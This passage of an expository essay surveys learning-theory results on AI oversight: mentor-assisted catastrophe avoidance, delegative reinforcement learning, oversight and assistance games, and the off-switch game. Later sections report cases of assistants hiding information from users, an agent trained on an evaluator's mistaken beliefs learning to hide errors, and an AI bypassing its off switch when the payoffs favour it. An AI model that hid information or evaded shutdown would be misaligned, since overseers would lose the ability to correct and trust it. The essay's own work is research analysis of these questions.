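| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The learner in the first row has an ordinary regret of 1,000 compared with a perfectly safe alternative, an average of only 0.001 per round. This regret equals √n, the rate of an easy game, yet the learner is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

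The product also depends on how the learner spreads its risks. If it takes a 50% risk twice and no other risks, the risks add up to 1, as in the second row, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25% instead of 37%. When the sum is small, the spread hardly matters, because the chance of a catastrophe is at most the sum of the risks.

Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the horizon grows. A risk the learner has already taken doesn't go away, but the learner knows the horizon in advance, so it can be more cautious from the start when the horizon is longer.

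### Seeing an action instead of a loss

The learner may ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take for the current input. The learner takes that action and gets the mentor's payoff, but it never sees its own payoff or the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues justify hiding the payoffs by noting that people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

A mentor's action reveals much less than a true label, from which a spam filter can work out what every action would have lost. Suppose a driver who supervises a self-driving car always brakes in a certain situation, at a risk of 0.1%. Swerving might carry no risk or a risk of 5%. The driver brakes in either case, so the car can't find out which is true by asking. If the benchmark were the best action, this game would be hopeless.

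The learner is instead compared with the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all n rounds minus the learner's, so a car that always brakes has no regret. Low regret guarantees little when the mentor is unlikely to avoid catastrophe. If the mentor avoids it with a probability of 1% and the learner with a probability of 0.01%, the regret is below 0.01, although the learner is a hundred times less likely to succeed. The conference version by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) defines regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is 4.6 in this example.

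In return, the learner finds out which actions are safe without anyone having to try a dangerous one. Because the algorithm never uses payoffs, its guarantee holds for all payoff functions that satisfy the assumptions.

### Why occasional questions can fail

To act without asking, the learner has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

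| μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption requires a different measure of distance, under which the two spots are far apart.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which a learner asks the mentor tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. In the proof, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The result holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

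The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into sections. Each section has its own correct action, and learning it gives no information about the correct action in other sections. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section, and in the middle it has the largest risk that local generalization allows.

With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and a learner that asks 1,000 times, a wrong action causes catastrophe with probability at most 1/20,000, and 1/40,000 on average. The learner never gets an answer in at least 9,000 sections, and there it is wrong about half the time, or in about 450,000 rounds. The risks from those rounds add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

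The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions but well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would be so harmless that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the learner knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. The set must have a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if an adversary can't concentrate the inputs too heavily on a few points. These are conditions under which ordinary online learning is possible. The algorithm keeps exponential weights over the candidates, or over a finite set that approximates them, and does the following in each round:

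1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action it proposes.
3. If no similar input is on record for which the mentor chose that action, it asks the mentor and records the answer. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes. The check in the third step limits the risk of each mistake, because the learner acts alone only if the mentor has approved the same action for a similar input.

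Suppose the inputs have one dimension and there are a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks at random in a tenth of the rounds. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant input is more than 1/10,000 away, which happens about 10,000 times. It makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 1/10,000 each, so its regret is about 0.01. With D dimensions and n rounds, the regret is of order n^(−1/(2D+1)) and the number of questions is of order n^((4D+1)/(4D+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The share of rounds in which the learner asks therefore tends to zero as n grows.

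### Actions with lasting consequences

In this model only catastrophe matters, and the learner's actions don't otherwise affect its future. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to Markov decision processes with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The agent must now collect reward as well as stay safe. Its regret compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting state. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later step adds to the regret.

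The proof builds the algorithm from an ordinary one in three steps. The figures are again for one dimension and a million rounds, and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

1. *From full feedback to active learning.* As in label-efficient prediction, the researchers run an ordinary full-feedback algorithm only on a random sample of k rounds, in which the agent asks the mentor. If the ordinary algorithm makes R(k) mistakes in k rounds, the new one makes at most (n/k) · R(k) in n rounds. With k = 31,600, this is about 32 mistakes.
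2. *From active learning to avoiding catastrophe.* The agent also asks about every state that is more than 0.001 away from all relevant earlier ones, which adds about 1,000 questions. Each mistake then has a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.032.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward.* The algorithm stays the same. A wrong action matters because it may lead to states that the mentor would not have reached. The proof treats this as the catastrophe. Since it can't cost more than the reward of the whole run, the regret is at most n + 1 times the result of the second step, or about 32,000.

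The settings are a choice. With a distance of 0.0001 in the second step, the total risk would fall to 0.003 and the number of questions about unfamiliar states would rise to 10,000. The paper's own settings give:

| Dimensions | Regret in the catastrophe model | Questions in a million rounds | Regret in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 530,000 | 530,000 |

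With ten dimensions, halving the first figure takes a horizon about four million times as long. The table leaves out a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million rounds, so the actual guarantees are even weaker. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and building one is an open research problem. It also starts with no data, and they expect an initial data set would greatly reduce the number of questions.

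*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) provides some evidence that the basic idea is useful. It compares several rules for when to ask for help in the video game CoinRun, where agents tend to learn a goal that matches the true one only during training. In these experiments, asking for help improved performance consistently.

Because regret now includes the later effects of a mistake, low average regret provides some safety. Suppose the mentor receives a reward of 1 at each of n steps. If an agent has probability q of entering a trap at the start and receiving 0 from then on, its expected regret is about qn, so an average regret of 0.03 limits q to about 3%. But low average regret protects poorly against late disasters. An agent that is certain to wreck its machine with 1,000 of a million steps left loses only 0.001 per step on average.

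### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's earlier work on delegation has a more ambitious benchmark, the optimal policy. In each round the agent either acts or hands the decision to an advisor and observes what the advisor does. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) lets the agent see its reward and calls an advisor "sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

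- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

A sane advisor can be bad at the task. For example, if all actions are safe, an advisor who acts at random is sane, but an agent that always delegated to them would have linear regret. The agent uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe and the rewards to learn which are good, so it can end up much better at the task than the advisor.

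The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis from time to time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps the agent rule out hypotheses.

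With 1/(1 − γ) again as the horizon n, the regret is of order n^(3/4). The 2019 paper adds that the number of delegations grows only as n^(1/4). For a million steps and constants of 1, the regret is about 32,000 and the agent delegates about 32 times. But the regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound exceeds the total reward unless the horizon is longer than about a trillion steps.

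In Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor sees the reward, so the agent needs more than a sane advisor. If an advisor picks the best action 10% of the time and a mediocre one 90% of the time, the agent can't tell which is better. The advisor therefore has to prefer better actions, in proportion to what is at stake.

Kosoy's example has three actions. The first leads to a trap, the second earns 0 and the third earns 1. For a horizon of n = 1,000,000, the advisor's probability of entering the trap must be below about e^(−10,000), but the advisor need only choose the third action slightly over 1% more often than the second. The agent delegates to the advisor about n^(2/3) = 10,000 times, which is enough to detect this difference, and from then on takes the action it has seen the advisor take most often.

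| | Only the advisor sees the reward | The agent sees the reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the advisor must do about traps | Enter them with a vanishingly small probability | Never enter them |
| How good the advisor's other choices must be | The best action must be the most likely | A nearly optimal action must be possible |
| Order of the regret bound | n^(2/3) | n^(3/4) |

The agent that sees more has the weaker bound because Kosoy assumes less about its advisor. The n^(2/3) rate is the same as in a hard game and comes from a similar trade-off, in this case between the losses from acting alone and the number of delegations.

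A reader asked how the regret could be sublinear if there is always some chance that the advisor falls into a trap. Kosoy replied that the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon n grows. If the probability of a trap tends to zero, that probability times n grows more slowly than n.

It is a strong assumption that the advisor knows which actions lead to traps, so Kosoy also considers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. If the agent correctly regards those beliefs as well calibrated, it does nearly as well as anyone with the same beliefs could. Both 2017 versions also allow "corrupt" states, in which the advisor or the reward signal is no longer reliable, but they require the advisor to avoid those states. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans and notes that it rules out using the model for an AI system that is supposed to prevent catastrophes its advisor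 couldn't prevent.

### The objection about reachable states

In a comment on the "merely sane" post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to apply only to ergodic processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such processes have no traps, so the theorem would be pointless. Cohen pointed to a line in one of the proofs that assumes the agent can reach every state from the starting state and discards any it can't reach. Cohen wrote that this might leave only one state. There is no reply under the post.

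The objection appears to confuse being able to reach every state from the start with being able to return to every state. In the example with actions a and b, the agent can reach both states from the start, so the proof discards neither. But the agent can't return from the trap, so the process isn't ergodic. Discarding states that no policy visits doesn't change the problem.

Kosoy agreed, in the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, that problems arise for processes that are neither finite nor sufficiently ergodic. *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* gives a counterexample in which a sane advisor is not enough. Kosoy suggested, as a possible remedy, assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take very long. A reader replied that this is usually impossible in the real world, but Kosoy thought it would hold approximately,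 because most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible effects. Neither offered evidence, and how well the assumption holds probably differs between fields such as office work and surgery.

### Acting without a mentor

If nobody is available to ask, the learner needs another safe option. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the learner either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The policy is known to be good for one familiar input. The learner gets no information when it does nothing, as in the apple-tasting game, where it sees results only for the items it releases.

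One careless action can then make the expected regret infinite. Suppose the distance from the familiar input is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If the reward falls by L per unit of distance, the expected loss of a learner that always acts in the first round is also infinite.

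Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and not where its evidence already shows that acting is harmful. The region grows with the horizon n. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret grows more slowly than n, though the bound again worsens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

The method needs some inputs that are close enough for a safe test. If every input lies at a distance of n, following the policy might earn 1 each time or lose about Ln on the first attempt. A learner that never follows the policy may miss a total reward of n, and one that follows it even once may lose about as much or more, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

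## When learner and overseer adapt to each other

The classification theorem assumes that the feedback matrix never changes and that the learner knows it from the start. The theory needs only small changes to handle random feedback if the learner knows how likely each symbol is, as in *No Internal Regret via Neighborhood Watch* (2011). But people also change how they respond, sometimes because of the learner's own behaviour. A reviewer who has seen a hundred harmless requests for approval may start approving them unread, and an approval would then no longer show that the reviewer had checked the request.

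Regret also becomes harder to interpret. The usual benchmark calculates what another action would have lost on the outcomes that occurred, but if the overseer reacts to the learner, another action would have led to other outcomes. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played one action from the start. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than n against an adversary with unlimited memory. For example, an overseer who permanently withdraws trust after a bad first action has the same effect as one of Kosoy's traps.

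### A robot that knows of a danger

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see. The operator knows how much she cares about speed and accidents, which the robot doesn't know. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this as a game in which each round goes as follows:

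1. A fixed policy proposes an action, which both players see.
2. The robot decides whether to act or ask. At the same time, the operator decides whether to trust the robot or oversee it.
3. If the robot asks and the operator oversees, she can stop the action or replace it. Otherwise the robot carries it out. She can't stop a robot that doesn't ask.
4. Both see the result, such as a toppled stack. They share a reward that depends on the result and the operator's values, minus a price for asking and one for overseeing. The robot never sees the value of this reward.

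The state of the bracket and the operator's values stay the same from round to round.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) had introduced the same four choices without private information. It proved that, under certain conditions, the human never loses when the AI gains by acting instead of asking. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward. In the paper's main experiment, the players learned to coordinate on 144 tool-use tasks, though a language model also played the human's role.

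Tong's example shows that a shared reward is not enough when each side has private information. To the operator, the retrieval is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and 430 if it is sound, while stopping the robot is worth 0. She puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. She would intervene only if she put that chance above 430/1,270, or 34%. If she treats a question from the robot as uninformative, asking doesn't change her decision and lowers the reward by 100, so the robot doesn't ask.

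If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question itself is a warning, and the operator stops the robot however unlikely she had thought damage was. The robot isn't sure that she minds accidents this much, but asking is worthwhile if it puts the probability that she does above 100/840, or about 12%. Harm is then avoidable, but it still happens if the operator ignores the meaning of the question and her own estimate of the probability of damage is at most 34%.

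### How a question changes the game

One can write the robot's choice as a small partial monitoring game, though Tong doesn't use that framework. Suppose the robot knows that the bracket is damaged, and that the retrieval is worth 0 to an operator who doesn't mind accidents.

| Action | Loss if she minds | Loss if she doesn't | Symbols, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 840 | 0 | blank, blank |
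| Ask an operator who heeds questions | 100 | 100 | "stop", "go ahead" |
| Ask an operator who ignores them | 940 | 100 | "go ahead", "go ahead" |

If the operator responds to questions, the game is apple tasting in which a bad output loses 8.4 times as much as a check. This game is easy, and the border between its two cells is at 1/8.4, which is Tong's threshold of 12%. If the operator ignores questions, asking always loses 100 more than acting, so the game is trivial. A robot that always acts then has no regret, even though it loses 840 with each action if the operator minds.

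The row for asking is therefore no longer fixed. One can still check observability for each way the operator might respond, but the theorem doesn't cover a robot whose earlier questions change her response. If it asks about everything, its questions stop being informative and the easy game may turn into the trivial one. Tong accordingly suggests keeping questions scarce. (The √n rate of easy games matters only if the operator's values vary. Since Tong keeps them constant, one informed answer reveals them.)

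How the operator responds also affects what she and the robot learn from each other. When the robot acts without asking, it learns nothing about her values, because it sees neither the reward nor whether she was willing to oversee. When it asks and she understands the signal, she learns of the hazard and her decision reveals her values. If she ignores its questions and always trusts it, its estimate of her values never changes.

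She can still learn from accidents. In the warehouse, any result that a retrieval can produce with a damaged bracket is at least twice as likely as it would be with a sound one. A single retrieval with a damaged bracket therefore raises her estimate of the probability of damage from 30% to at least 46%. That is enough to make her intervene next time, but the average loss from that retrieval is 840. Subtler hazards take longer to detect. If damage raised the failure rate only from 5% to 10%, and she started with an estimate of 5%, Tong's bounds imply that her estimate would take an average of 110 to 144 retrievals to pass 34%.

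Alternatively, the robot can ask even though it expects her to ignore the first question. If she understands afterwards what the question meant, she can intervene from the next round on. Tong proves that if the robot's estimated probability that she minds exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor γ (about 13% for γ = 0.9), always asking about hazards beats never asking. The best combination of waiting for accidents and asking is an open problem.

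### When an assistant hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) study assistants that can influence what the human sees. The human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each sees only part of the world. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than a second if adding noise to the first, or discarding part of it, can reproduce the second.

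An optimal assistant never needs to interfere if the human responds optimally and the assistant either has no private information or can tell her everything it sees. Without those conditions, Emmons and colleagues find three reasons to interfere.

The first is to pass on private information. A user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but cannot tell her directly, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

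The second is to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user picks between two computers, neither of which has a graphics processor. Her choice doesn't normally reveal whether she would prefer a computer with one. If the assistant makes one of the two appear to have a graphics processor, her choice does reveal this, and the assistant can use what it learns in later jobs. The assistant doesn't need to do this if she can state her preferences.

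The third is to make a decision easier. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The full manual gives the exact value of each, while a summary shows only which is better. In the paper's example, the difference in value is equally likely to be 1 or 7, so a user who has read only the summary expects a difference of 4. In the model, people make more mistakes when the difference looks small. With the rationality parameter set to 1, the user's expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

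Whether hiding information helps depends partly on whether the human knows the assistant's rule. A user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy, as this user can, instead of each action separately. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, although she may be less certain.

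All three kinds of interference benefit the human because the assistant maximises her actual reward, but the same behaviour can harm her if the assistant maximises her approval or misjudges what she needs. In the earlier CUDA example, training on an evaluator's mistaken beliefs led an agent to hide errors. In a similar example from Emmons and colleagues, an optimal assistant turns error logging on, which lets the user run her experiment only when the installation has worked and raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. A shortened list or a missing error message isn't enough to tell which kind of assistant produced it.

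They also simulated a choice among five products, in which the human saw one attribute of each product and the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them. The assistant could hide products from her. When it had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discarded what the human knew about it. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by effectively making the choice for her, hiding four of the five products.

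In this model, what the human sees and the feedback she gives are no longer fixed. If she follows a fixed and known policy, one can treat her as part of the environment and ask whether her responses distinguish the reward functions that matter. If she adapts, one can still compare how informative different signals are. This comparison is related to global observability. If a learner can estimate a loss difference from the less informative signal, it can also estimate it from the more informative one, because it can add noise to the more informative signal to simulate the other.

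### An assistant that bypasses its off switch

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait without lowering the reward they share. Garber, Subramani and colleagues show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that waiting can lower this reward when each side has private information.

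In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user should stop it on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The AI then bypasses its off switch half the time, although its payoffs are the same as the user's. If it could tell the user which type of code it had written, always waiting would be best, with an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

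In general, if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, some optimal pair has it never wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best policy is to wait for only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. A limited communication channel can have the same effect. These results assume a single round and no penalty for using the human's time.

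*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a separate utility term for waiting, weighted so heavily that no task benefit can outweigh it. The AI then always waits, whatever each side knows. In the file example without messages, this would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi also proves that an AI that accepts shutdown need not benefit people overall. The proof of overall benefit requires a human who switches the AI off whenever she expects harm, and a shutdown that does no harm on average.

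The payoffs in the off-switch game are fixed and known, but the human's response when the AI waits depends on what she thinks the waiting means. The game has only one round and its probabilities are known, so there is nothing to estimate over time and observability plays no role. The closest equivalent to observability is the condition that one side's observations add nothing to the other's.

### When both sides learn

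In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove regret bounds for a human and an assistant who both learn. In each round, the human has a preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and then acts. Both see the resulting reward. Regret is measured against the best pair of fixed policies.

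Finding that pair can take too much computation. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can in general guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the pair's reward with regret that grows clearly more slowly than n. Measured against that 63%, their algorithms have regret of order n^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The human changes policy only about √n times, and the assistant adapts quickly after each change. An assistant that has to follow p changes has regret of about √(np), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds and 1,000 changes. The rate improves to √n if the two agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a new policy.

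These bounds require that the sequence of preferences not react to the players. If the preferences do react, and the human has only two actions to signal three possible preferences, the regret compared with the full reward of the best pair is at least n/6, or about 167,000 over a million rounds.

Here the human's policy is no longer fixed, so the meaning of her actions can change. But the assistant always sees the reward, so for any fixed human policy it faces a bandit problem and observability is guaranteed. Tong's robot doesn't see the reward, and Tong proves no regret bound for it.

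### Why study a fixed overseer?

A system may learn badly from human approval because one side is acting strategically or because the approvals lack the necessary information. Assuming a fixed, truthful overseer helps separate these causes, because if the game is still hopeless, strategy can't be the whole explanation. In the installation game, an evaluator who honestly reports what the log shows can't help the agent distinguish a script that works from one that fails silently. Better incentives for either of them would not change this if the feedback stayed the same.

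Even when a game is hopeless, people and AI systems may be able to solve the problem together by giving the symbols a new meaning. For example, the user choosing between two computers without graphics processors could agree to pick the first whenever she would prefer one with a graphics processor. This would change the feedback matrix, and a hopeless game can't be solved without such a change. An easy game doesn't guarantee success either when the overseer reacts to the learner, since a robot that asks too often may lose the operator's attention.

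Results for fixed overseers also help in building algorithms for overseers who react to the learner. Arora and colleagues prove that any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret can be converted into one with sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes the method, which groups rounds into blocks longer than that memory. For instance, if a reviewer's response depends on the last ten answers, a learner can use one way of answering for a hundred rounds. After the first ten, the responses depend only on that way of answering, so the learner can compare it with others, though it learns more slowly. The method does not work if the reviewer never forgets a serious mistake, because no block would be long enough.
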